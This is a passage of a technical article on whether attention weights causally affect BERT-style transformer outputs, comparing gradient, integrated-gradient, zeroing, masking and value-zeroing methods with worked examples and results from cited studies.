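# Do attention weights causally affect transformer outputs? Gradient, ablation and patching tests in BERT-style models

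## Attention weights, special tokens and what a causal effect means

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and updates those vectors layer by layer. Attention updates each token's vector using information from the others, and a set of numbers called attention weights determines how strongly each token draws on every other. The weights are easy to display as a map over the words of a sentence, and researchers have long used such maps to study what happens inside these models.

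A map of attention weights doesn't show how much they affect the prediction. This problem is easy to see in BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, because its largest weights often fall on punctuation and on [CLS] and [SEP], two marker tokens that don't represent words. Whether changing those weights would change BERT's predictions is a causal question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one changes them.

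### Inside one attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer from layers that each contain several parallel attention heads. A head multiplies the vector x_i of each token i by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The query q_i and the key k_j determine how much of the value v_j the head adds to its output for token i.

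The head first computes a score for each pair of tokens, the attention logit:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

Here d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large logits push the next step into a region where its gradients almost vanish. That next step, the softmax, turns the logits of token i into attention weights:

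a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

The weights of one token in one head are all positive and sum to one. A head therefore cannot attend to nothing, and nobody can raise one logit without shrinking the token's other weights. Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each scaled by its weight:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Token j therefore contributes a_ij v_j to token i, so the size of its contribution depends on the length of the value vector as well as the weight. In an invented example, a weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.05 on a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.1, so the second token contributes more with a twelfth of the weight.

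The layer then joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix W^O, which is equivalent to giving each head its own projection and summing. It adds this sum to its input vector and normalises the result, which Vaswani and colleagues write as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, followed by the same add-and-normalise step. Each attention head and feed-forward network takes its input from a running vector and adds its output back instead of replacing the vector, which is why interpretability researchers call the vector the residual stream.

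### BERT and its two special tokens

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) stacked such layers into an encoder, a transformer in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides. In a decoder such as GPT, a token cannot attend to later tokens. The base model has 12 layers of 12 heads, vectors of 768 entries and 110 million parameters. Most of the experiments below study its 144 heads.

The input always starts with [CLS], and [SEP] follows each text segment, so a pair of texts becomes [CLS], text A, [SEP], text B, [SEP]. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned embeddings, one each for the token, its position and its segment.

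Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks at once. For the masked-word task, they selected 15% of the tokens at random, replaced 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random token, left the other 10% unchanged, and had the model predict the originals. For the next-sentence task, they paired segment A with its real successor half of the time and with a random segment otherwise. The model had to tell the two cases apart from the final [CLS] vector, and did so with 97% to 98% accuracy. When BERT is fine-tuned as a classifier, the new output layer also takes only the final [CLS] vector as input.

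This affects any test of attention, because in the twelfth and final layer of such a classifier, only the weights with which [CLS] attends to other tokens can change the output. No later layer remains to pass the results of the other tokens' attention to [CLS]. Similarly, in the masked-word task, the final-layer attention weights of tokens the model does not have to predict cannot change its predictions. In all earlier layers, every weight can affect the prediction, if only slightly.

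### Where the attention goes, layer by layer

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) gave the standard description in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments and averaged the attention each head put on each type of token. Each segment was two consecutive paragraphs, at most 128 tokens in total, with no words masked. Early-layer heads put much of their attention on [CLS], middle-layer heads on [SEP], and deep-layer heads on periods and commas. Often more than half of a head's attention went to these few tokens.

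Over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 fell on [SEP]. Most segments were 128 tokens long and contained [SEP] twice, and a token that occurs twice in such a segment would get about 1/64 of the attention on average. [SEP] got more than thirty times that. An uncased version of BERT showed a similar pattern, so the result is probably not an accident of one training run. Clark and colleagues point out that [CLS] and [SEP] are present in every input and never masked, and that periods and commas are the most common tokens after "the". They also suspect that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply, but this hypothesis needs separate tests.

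Some heads don't follow this pattern. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put over half of their attention on the previous token, and five others, in layers 1 to 6, put over half on the next one. In the last layer, the [CLS] token spreads its attention widely. The entropy of its weights there averages 3.89 nats, equivalent to attending equally to about 49 tokens. This is consistent with its role in collecting information for next-sentence prediction.

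Later work uses the term attention sink for a token that receives a large share of attention from many others. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) define token j as a sink if a_ij exceeds a threshold (typically the 90th percentile of the weights) for at least a set fraction of the tokens i (typically 30% to 50%). They studied BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual encoder with 24 layers, on Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. In the early layers of both models, every head they counted as specialised was specialised on the first token. Every such head was specialised on the end token from the middle layers of BERT and in the late layers of XLM-RoBERTa.

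That "all" refers only to specialised heads, of which XLM-RoBERTa had 77, not to every head or to all of the attention. Ruscio and colleagues also measured the share of attention that fell on sinks of any kind, using an 80th-percentile threshold on a subset of 50 sentences. In BERT the share rose from 32% in the first layer to an average of 72% in the middle layers and 77% in the last. In XLM-RoBERTa it rose from 28% in the first layer to a peak of 85% in the third-to-last, then fell to 44% in the last. Some positions always exceed a percentile threshold, so the rise is more informative than the level.

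Both measurements show attention shifting from the first token to the last, even though the texts differed considerably in length. They agree less about the deepest layers of BERT, where Clark and colleagues found attention on punctuation. *JTCSE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, is compatible with both results, since it reports that the deeper layers of BERT-like models attend to [SEP] or the final punctuation mark at the expense of [CLS]. Fine-tuning can also change which tokens receive attention. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies, notes that both [CLS] and [SEP] receive much attention after fine-tuning, depending on the task.

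Many studies of BERT's attention leave out the special tokens and look only at attention between words. Rogers and colleagues object that this is not warranted if attention to special tokens matters for the model's predictions. Attention maps cannot establish whether it does.

### What counts as an effect

Attention weights appear in the formula for o_i, so in general they can affect the output, but how much a given change to them matters is an open question. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that testing this is easier than testing a drug. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but they can run the same model on the same sentence twice, changing one thing the second time. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of that change for that sentence.

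Whether attention maps make good explanations for people is a separate, long-debated question. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish plausibility, which is agreement with human intuition, from faithfulness, which is accuracy about what the model uses. A map can have either property without the other.

"The effect of attention to [SEP]" can refer to several quantities, depending on which unit the experimenter changes, how they change it, what the model recomputes afterwards, and which output they measure.

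An intervention can change a single weight, the weight between two tokens in all heads, all attention to [SEP], or a whole head. On a 128-token input, BERT-base computes 128 × 128 weights in each of its 144 heads, about 2.4 million in total. Changes with small individual effects can have a large joint effect. Kadem and Zheng note that if two heads do the same job, removing either one looks harmless, but removing both does not. Sometimes the individual effects nearly add up to the joint effect. Vig and colleagues, working mainly on the decoder GPT-2, found that the summed effects of single heads on gender bias differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3%. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

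An experimenter can change an attention weight by a tiny amount, set it to zero, or replace it with its value on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows how much such choices can affect results, though not in BERT. It tests how well a circuit, a set of components proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour, preserves that behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. Scores were lower when the experiment replaced the disabled activations with ones from other prompts than when it replaced them with averages. The difference was statistically significant when the experiment disabled whole components, but not when it disabled the connections between them.

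If a researcher sets a head's attention to [SEP] to zero in layer 4, the total effect includes everything that layers 5 to 12 do differently as a result. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds fixed what all later components add to the residual stream and measures the change in the output that remains. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token (the model's output score for that token), but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3.

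*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such compensation in a decoder, where removing one attention layer increased the impact of a later one. The model had trained without dropout, the random disabling of units during training, so dropout did not cause the compensation. Measuring the direct effect in BERT also requires deciding whether to freeze the normalisation too. Each layer normalises the stream after adding to it, so a change in one head's output rescales everything else in the stream unless the normalisation is frozen.

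Vig and colleagues use "direct" and "total" differently, because they start from a change to the input. One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the change swaps "she" for "he". Let y be the ratio of the probabilities of two continuations, "was screaming" and "was caring", let x and x′ be the old and new inputs, and let z be a head's attention weights. Then:

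- Total effect: y(x′, z from x′) / y(x, z from x) − 1
- Natural direct effect: y(x′, z from x) / y(x, z from x) − 1
- Natural indirect effect: y(x, z from x′) / y(x, z from x) − 1

The natural indirect effect is measured by keeping the old sentence, inserting the attention weights from the new one and letting the later layers run. It is therefore the total effect, as defined in the previous paragraphs, of replacing the weights.

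*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) explains that, under these definitions, only a linear model guarantees that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. Attention is not linear in this sense because it multiplies weights by values. If a weight and a value both go from 0 to 1 when the input changes, their product also goes from 0 to 1, but changing only one of them leaves the product at 0. The 2022 paper uses a definition based on log odds ratios, under which the effects sum exactly even when the parts interact. Vig and colleagues found that the sum held approximately in their models anyway, which they call surprising.

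The same pair of runs can yield very different effect sizes depending on how the output is measured. For the prompt "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues' model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1, and the total effect was 92.6. If each pair of probabilities is instead rescaled to sum to one and "she" is subtracted from "he", the result moves from −0.76 to 0.86, a change of 1.6 on a scale where the maximum is 2. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under several such measures. Accuracy is a much coarser measure, because it stays the same when a classifier's confidence in the right answer falls from 98% to 60%.

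## Gradients: the effect of a very small change in attention

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes by a very small amount. The gradient for an attention weight usually measures how the loss changes with that weight. Training minimises the loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. One backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, computes the gradients for all of BERT's attention weights, whereas removing the weights one by one would take a separate run for each. But a gradient only describes what happens close to the weights the model computed, and attention has two gradients that can disagree about the same token.

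### The weight gradient and the logit gradient

Let g_i be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the head output o_i. Each entry of g_i gives the rate at which the loss changes as the matching entry of o_i increases. In BERT, g_i reflects everything that happens after the head, including all later layers.

A head's weights for token i can only reach the loss through o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j. Raising a_ij by a small amount ε adds ε v_j to o_i, which changes the loss by ε g_i · v_j. The gradient for the weight is therefore:

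∂L/∂a_ij = g_i · v_j

A positive value means that more attention to token j would raise the loss.

The softmax never changes one weight alone, however. Raising the logit s_ij by ε raises a_ij by ε a_ij (1 − a_ij) and lowers every other weight a_il by ε a_ij a_il. Multiplying each of these changes by its weight gradient and adding them up gives the gradient for the logit:

∂L/∂s_ij = a_ij (g_i · v_j − Σ_l a_il g_i · v_l) = a_ij g_i · (v_j − o_i)

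Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive both formulas for a model with a single attention head. The same algebra holds for any head in a deep model; the only difference is that g_i is harder to compute.

The weight gradient measures the effect of slightly increasing a_ij while holding the other weights fixed, so the token's weights sum to slightly more than one. The logit gradient measures the effect of moving attention to token j from the other tokens, so it compares v_j with o_i, the head's current average of the value vectors. Adding the same vector to every value vector in the head would shift all the weight gradients but leave the logit gradients unchanged, because o_i would shift too.

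The weight gradient also doesn't include a_ij as a factor. A token with 90% of a head's attention has a tiny weight gradient if its value vector is close to zero, or if the loss barely changes when the head's output moves in that vector's direction. Clark and colleagues used gradients of this kind to test whether attention to [SEP] affects BERT's output.

An invented head with three tokens shows how far the measures can diverge:

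| Token | Weight | Weight gradient | Weight × gradient | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.101 |
| "not" | 0.08 | −1.50 | −0.120 | −0.113 |
| "the" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The weight gradient for [SEP] is close to zero, but its logit gradient is almost as large as that of "not". This is because raising the [SEP] logit takes attention away from "not", and attention to "not" was lowering the loss. A claim that attention to [SEP] has almost no gradient is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the gradient is for the weight or the logit.

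Both routes appear together in the gradient for a token's embedding, the vector that enters the model. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, calculated it exactly for a one-layer classifier that reads [CLS], without feed-forward networks or a residual stream. With a single head, the gradient of the classifier's score f for the embedding e_t of token t is:

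∇f = a_t W_vᵀ w + (a_t / √d_k) (w · (v_t − o)) W_kᵀ q

Here w holds the weights of the final linear layer, o and q are the head output and query of [CLS], and W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value vector. The second is the effect of changing its key, and it contains the logit gradient, with w in place of g_i.

Both terms are proportional to a_t, which helps explain why attention weights correlate with input gradients in some simple models. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper ones. Their formula also shows why a token with a large attention weight can lower the score: attention weights are always positive, so the sign of the token's contribution depends on w and the value vector.

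### Raw gradient, absolute gradient, and weight times gradient

Studies turn the weight gradient into an importance score in several ways. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity, how much changing an input would change the output, from saliency, how much the input contributed to the output the model produced. They make this distinction for word embeddings, but it also applies to attention weights.

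The raw gradient g_i · v_j measures sensitivity, which is how fast and in which direction the loss would change if the head attended slightly more to token j. It can be large for a token to which the head gives almost no attention, as long as the model would respond to that token's value vector.

The absolute value of the gradient measures how fast the loss would change, but not whether the weight helps or hurts. It is useful for averages over many examples, where a weight that helps in half of them and hurts in the other half would otherwise average out to zero.

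Weight times gradient, a_ij g_i · v_j, measures saliency. It is a linear estimate, with the sign reversed, of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero and the other weights stayed the same. In the table, "the" has 25 times the raw gradient of [SEP] but a smaller product, because its attention weight is so small.

Unlike these three scores, the logit gradient estimates what happens when one token loses attention and the other tokens gain it, but only for small changes.

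### Saturation

Consider a head with two tokens. The difference v_1 − o is then (1 − a_1)(v_1 − v_2), so the logit gradient of the first token becomes:

∂L/∂s_1 = a_1 (1 − a_1) g · (v_1 − v_2)

The factor a_1 (1 − a_1) is 0.25 when the head splits its attention evenly. When a_1 is 0.999, the factor is about 0.001 and the gradient is close to zero. Yet masking the first token (removing it before the softmax) gives the second token all the attention, which changes the head output by 0.999 (v_2 − v_1), almost the full difference between the two vectors.

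The logit gradient is small because the softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1. A weight of 0.999 requires a lead of about 6.9 in the logits, and reducing that lead by 1 still leaves the weight at 0.997. A small logit gradient can therefore mean either that the token is irrelevant or that the head gives it so much weight that small logit changes barely affect the output.

The weight gradient g · v_1 doesn't contain this factor. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this to correct attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an internal quantity from gradients. For a changed query or key, the corrected method recomputes the softmax exactly and multiplies the resulting change in each weight by that weight's gradient. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On one pair of prompts in the decoder Pythia-12B,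 this correction accounted for most of the reduction in the number of important components missed, compared with the original method.

A logit gradient can also vanish when no single weight dominates. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, rewrite it as a sum over pairs of tokens, which in the notation used here is:

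∂L/∂s_ij = a_ij Σ_l a_il g_i · (v_j − v_l)

If all the tokens with substantial weight have similar value vectors, every term is close to zero. In one example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because its weight shifts to the other, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by weight times gradient, in decoder language models. They found it in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 occurrences per input depending on the model and dataset. They did not test BERT, but a BERT head that divides its attention between two [SEP] tokens with similar value vectors would meet the same condition.

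One remedy is to recompute the softmax at a temperature of 2 in the backward pass, while the forward pass keeps the ordinary weights. The higher temperature flattens the recomputed weights, so the comparison includes more tokens. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) lists the same rule. The resulting gradient was closer to the effect of removing the two largest logits together.

The temperature rule's practical benefit is less clear. The full method also freezes the normalisation and halves the gradients of products, and these parts seem to matter more. One standard measure is how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-ranked words are deleted. For a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, this fall was 0.69 with the full method, 0.68 without the temperature rule and 0.36 without the frozen normalisation. Edin and colleagues also accept that the ordinary gradient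 is right for questions about a single logit. In their example, removing one of the two tokens really does have no effect.

The loss can also saturate. Its gradient with respect to the class scores is the predicted probability minus one for the correct class, and the predicted probability for each of the others. When a classifier gives the correct class 99.9% probability, these values are at most 0.001 in size, and all gradients earlier in the network shrink with them. An attention weight can therefore look unimportant on examples the model classifies correctly with high confidence. Taking the gradient of the class score instead of the loss removes this source of saturation.

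### Integrated gradients over attention matrices

Integrated gradients deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a path instead of measuring it at one point. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1 as the weight continues to 1. At a weight of 1, the gradient is zero, and so is weight times gradient. The average gradient over the whole path is 1, which correctly attributes the entire rise to the weight.

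Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied this to BERT's attention. Let A stand for the attention weights of all heads in one layer, A_h for those of head h, and F for the model's output, such as the probability of the correct label. The attribution of each weight in head h is:

Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the weights in the layer grow together from zero to their actual values. In practice a sum over m points replaces the integral:

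Attr_h(A) ≈ (A_h / m) ⊙ Σ_k ∂F((k/m)A)/∂A_h, for k = 1 to m

Hao and colleagues used 20 points, so their method requires 20 gradients, while multiplying the weight by its gradient requires only one. Computing them for BERT-base with a 128-token input took about a second on a V100 graphics card. Work on document rankers applies a similar average to single neurons.

If the integral is computed exactly, the attributions of all the attention weights in a layer add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between the normal output and the output when all those weights are set to zero. Each weight's share of that total generally differs from the effect of removing that weight alone.

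The intermediate points on the path are not valid attention distributions. At α = 0.5, each token's weights sum to 0.5, but softmax weights always sum to 1. Since a head's output is a weighted sum, halving all the weights halves the output of every head in the layer. The path therefore scales the head outputs up from zero, and the attributions depend partly on how BERT behaves in states that did not occur in training.

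The method also does not correct for saturation in the softmax, because it varies the weights after the softmax has produced them. If everything after the two-token head above were linear, the gradient would be the same at every point of the path, and the first token's attribution would be exactly its weight times its gradient. If that token's value vector were close to zero, its attribution would be too, although masking the token would make the head's output equal to v_2. Integrated gradients correct for flatness in later layers and the classifier.

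Hao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to classify whether one text entails another (MNLI and RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). As an illustration, they show one head processing an MNLI pair that the model classed as a contradiction. The weights between [SEP] and other tokens were relatively large, but their attributions were small. The largest attributions linked "don't" in the first text with "I know" in the second. This shows that attention weights and attributions can diverge, but one head on one example can't establish how often that happens.

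In a broader comparison, heads were removed from every layer in order of attribution or average attention weight. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution from each layer made accuracy collapse, while ranking by attention weight had a weaker effect. Keeping only the two heads with the highest attribution in each layer gave nearly 97% accuracy.

That last figure is suspiciously good, since the intact models reached at most 93% on any class in the four tasks. This is probably because the attributions were for the correct label, so the choice of heads already contained information about the answer. The comparison still indicates that attribution finds influential heads better than attention weight does, but it doesn't show that BERT needs only two heads per layer.

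A second experiment avoids most of this problem by fixing one ranking of heads for each task. Hao and colleagues scored each head by its largest attribution, averaged over 200 held-out examples, and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They compared this ranking with two others. Ranking heads by the accuracy lost when each was removed alone did much worse. Ranking them by the absolute value of weight times gradient, summed over the head, did about as well as attribution for most of the range. But with only 10% of the heads left on MNLI, attribution kept accuracy at about 60% and weight times gradient at about 40%, which is not far above guessing among three classes. So for ranking heads, the 20-fold increase in computation for attribution helped mainly under extreme pruning. The scores also agreed closely between the entailment and paraphrase tasks, but the important heads for sentiment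 were different.

Hao and colleagues also used the method to find weaknesses in the models. They took the word pairs with the highest attributions from 3,000 examples and inserted them into other inputs. Adding "with" and "math" to the second text cut accuracy on MNLI's entailment class from 82.9% to 0.8%. The inserted words clearly had a causal effect. But the baseline was the unaltered text, not text with other words inserted, so we can't tell from the drop how much better the attributions were than a random choice of words.

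### Does the sign match the real effect?

An attribution with a sign makes a prediction that removal can test. If a token has a large positive score, the model should become less confident without it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check this for the token x* with the largest score in absolute value. They remove it and compute the change in confidence for the class the model originally predicted:

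ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

A violation occurs when the explanation's score for x* and ΔC have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting the attention it receives to zero, and replacing it with a mask token or, for a region of an image, a zero vector.

The transformers in their study were VisualBERT and LXMERT, BERT-like models that answer questions about images. Random scores had the wrong sign in 47% of cases and raw attention weights in 45%, so raw attention was hardly better than chance. Multiplying attention weights by their gradients in the last layer lowered the rate to 29%, and combining attention and gradients across all layers lowered it to 21%. Integrated gradients, applied here to the input embeddings rather than to attention, had the wrong sign in 42% of cases.

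Three of the methods had lower violation rates on simpler recurrent and convolutional models with one attention mechanism: 31% for raw attention, 7% for weight times gradient and just under 10% for integrated gradients. When Liu and colleagues added layers to these models, violations became more frequent for almost every method.

They attribute the weakness of raw attention to its lack of a sign, but their own breakdown suggests this is only part of the explanation. On one set of visual questions the violation rates were:

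| Score | Violations |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 27% |
| Weight × absolute gradient | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 6% |

The product of the attention weight and the absolute gradient is never negative, just like the attention weight alone, yet it had far fewer violations. This improvement can only have come from ranking a different token first, one whose removal lowered the model's confidence. The size of the gradient therefore helped about as much as its sign, and using both worked much better than using either alone.

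The test covers only one token per example and doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a method can pass while being wrong about every other token. It also uses the result of removing a token as the correct answer, although an input with a token missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and average over three kinds of removal to reduce it.

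Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, also examined the gradient's sign, using vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They multiplied attention by the full gradient, its absolute value or, as is usual, only its positive part. With absolute gradients, the resulting maps highlighted the same regions whichever class they were meant to explain. Full gradients separated the classes in pictures of two animals, giving positive scores to one and negative scores to the other, but did poorly on pictures of a single object.

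To compare the methods numerically, Cui and colleagues joined a picture of a zebra to each of 5,000 test images and removed patches in order of their score for the original object. Full and positive-only gradients performed about equally when they removed the highest-scoring patches first, but full gradients did clearly better when they removed the lowest-scoring first. This was because full gradients gave the zebra negative scores, as evidence against the object, and the model recognised the object more often once the zebra was gone. The added zebra favours a method that can give negative scores, so the result applies best to inputs that contain evidence for more than one class.

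## Removal: zeroing, masking and value zeroing are different experiments

A removal experiment takes attention away and runs the rest of the model to measure the effect, which a gradient only estimates. A token's weights in one head sum to one, so removing a weight of 0.9 leaves 90% of that token's attention in the head unassigned. The experimenter can leave that share unassigned or redistribute it among the other tokens. For a token like [SEP], these two choices can give results that differ in both size and sign.

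### What each removal does to a head's output

Zeroing sets a_ij to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights as they were. The head output o_i = Σ_l a_il v_l loses one term:

Δo_i = −a_ij v_j

Masking removes token j before the softmax, usually by setting its logit to minus infinity or to a very large negative number. The remaining weights have to sum to one again, so each a_il becomes a_il / (1 − a_ij). The new output is what zeroing would leave, divided by 1 − a_ij:

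o_i′ = (o_i − a_ij v_j) / (1 − a_ij)

Subtracting o_i gives the change:

Δo_i = a_ij / (1 − a_ij) × (o_i − v_j)

The effect of masking therefore depends on how far v_j is from the head's current output. Masking a token whose value vector equals that output changes nothing, even if the vector is long. The fraction that multiplies this distance grows quickly with the attention weight, from 1 at a weight of 0.5 to 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

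If everything after the head is linear, zeroing the attention weight a_ij changes the loss by exactly minus the weight times its gradient, while masking it changes the loss by minus the logit gradient divided by 1 − a_ij. The logit gradient therefore understates the effect of masking by a factor of 10 when the weight is 0.9 and by a factor of 1,000 when it is 0.999.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use the same rescaling in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to estimate what happens when a language model loses one step of its written reasoning. They note that this only approximates deleting the step, because deletion also changes the keys and values of the text that follows. In BERT, where tokens attend in both directions, deleting a word can change the keys and values on both sides of it.

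Value zeroing replaces v_j with zeros and keeps all the attention weights. For one query token i in one head, the output changes by −a_ij v_j, exactly as with zeroing. But researchers usually zero the value vector in every head of a layer. This changes what the attention layer adds to token i by:

−Σ_h a_ij^h W_h v_j^h

Here h indexes the heads, and W_h is head h's part of the output matrix. The heads' contributions can reinforce or cancel each other, so the combined change may be smaller than the change from one head alone.

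If the experimenter zeroes token j's value vector for all query tokens, every token loses what it drew from token j, and later layers spread these losses further. Zeroing every weight towards token j in that layer would have exactly the same effect, but zeroing a single weight a_ij would do much less. Value zeroing preserves the attention weights only in the layer it edits, because later layers compute new weights from the changed vectors.

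### A worked example

Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.90, word A 0.08 and word B 0.02. For simplicity, let each value vector be a single number, with 0.05 for [SEP], 2 for word A and −1 for word B. Let g be 1, so any change in the head output changes the loss by the same amount. The head output is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.185.

| Removed token | Weight | Weight gradient | Change from zeroing | Change from masking |
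|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.045 | +1.215 |
| Word A | 0.08 | 2.00 | −0.160 | −0.158 |
| Word B | 0.02 | −1.00 | +0.020 | +0.024 |

Zeroing [SEP] lowers the output to 0.140. Masking it also raises the weight of word A from 0.08 to 0.80 and that of word B from 0.02 to 0.20, so the output rises to 1.400. That change is 27 times as large as the one from zeroing and in the opposite direction. [SEP] matters less than a third as much as word A when measured by zeroing, but almost eight times as much when measured by masking.

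Both results are correct. Zeroing measures what the value vector of [SEP] adds to the head output. Masking also includes the effect of redistributing [SEP]'s attention to the other words. The claim that a weight does not matter is therefore incomplete unless we say which change made no difference.

Zeroing and masking differ most clearly when a token's value vector is exactly zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out this case for decoders, whose attention sink is often the first token, but the algebra holds for any softmax head. The head's output equals 1 − a_sink times the output it would have if it attended only to the other tokens. Zeroing the sink's weight has no effect, while masking the sink removes the factor 1 − a_sink, which at a weight of 0.9 multiplies the output by ten.

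For word A, the two removals give nearly the same result. Masking redistributes the freed weight in proportion to the remaining weights, so [SEP] gets 98% of it, and [SEP] contributes little per unit of weight. As long as a sink with a small value vector stays in place, masking an ordinary word is much like zeroing it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes an ablation that relies on a sink in this way. It restricts each token to attending to the first token and itself, to keep the model in a reasonable working range.

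BERT's sentence-pair inputs contain two [SEP] tokens, which complicates masking further. Suppose the weight of 0.90 is split evenly between them and both have a value of 0.05. Zeroing one changes the output by −0.0225, and zeroing both changes it by twice as much, −0.045. Masking one changes the output by only +0.110, because the other [SEP] receives 82% of the freed weight. Masking both changes it by +1.215. An experiment that masks one [SEP] at a time could therefore miss most of their joint effect.

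Weakening a token's attention without removing it can mislead in a similar way. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) does this in text-to-image models by adding log η to a token's logit, where η = 1 leaves the attention unchanged and η = 0 amounts to masking. In the worked example, η = 0.5 only lowers the weight of [SEP] from 0.90 to 0.82 and changes the output by 0.110. At η = 0.1, the weight is 0.47 and the change is 0.576, which is still less than half the effect of complete masking.

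Wu and Summa found no significant change in how well the images matched the text at any η, or when they replaced the value vector with zeros or an average. But they verified the removal on the first token, which received only about 4.4% of the attention. If the experiment targeted that token throughout, masking enlarged the other weights by less than 5%, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the two kinds of removal differ.

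Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared masking and value zeroing on the same tokens in a transformer that controls a robot. They edited the first and last of the 50 tokens that represent the robot's planned actions, in every layer. The unedited model succeeded in 45.2% of 250 episodes. Masking raised success by 3.2 percentage points and value zeroing by 2.8, but neither change was statistically significant. The two tokens received only 5.4% of the attention that went to action tokens, so the formulas predict similar immediate effects. The result doesn't show that the two methods would agree for a token that receives half or more of a head's attention.

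A method's name doesn't always indicate which removal it performs. The reliable way to tell masking from zeroing is to check whether the remaining weights sum to one. "Attention knockout" usually means masking. In the encoder experiments of *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), it sets the chosen logits to minus infinity in every head of several neighbouring layers, and each token's weights still sum to one. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses the term for the same operation. Wei and colleagues describe setting attention weights to zero, but they then renormalise the rest, which is also masking.

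### Value zeroing as a measure of what tokens draw on

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing to measure how much each token draws on the others in a given layer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the layer normally and record its output vector for every token i.
2. Replace the value vector of token j with zeros in all heads, keeping the queries, keys and attention weights.
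3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, the normalisation and the feed-forward network.
4. Measure the cosine distance between the old and new output vectors of token i.

Cosine distance is zero when two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. Other distance measures gave the same pattern of results. Within one layer, tokens affect each other only through attention, so zeroing v_j once gives the score of token j for every token i. Repeating this for each token produces a complete map, which looks like an attention map but measures changes in the layer's output.

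The researchers chose not to delete token j from the layer's input, because deletion would change the queries and keys and therefore the attention pattern they wanted to study. Their score also covers the feed-forward network, which earlier corrections to attention maps had left out.

To test the method, they needed sentences with a clear cue for the model to rely on. They took 4,276 sentences covering three kinds of agreement from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical minimal pairs. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the model has to choose between "do" and "does", and the cue is the plural "pictures". They used half of the sentences for fine-tuning and the other half for testing. The models were BERT-base, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all encoders. BERT was 96% accurate before fine-tuning and 99% after it.

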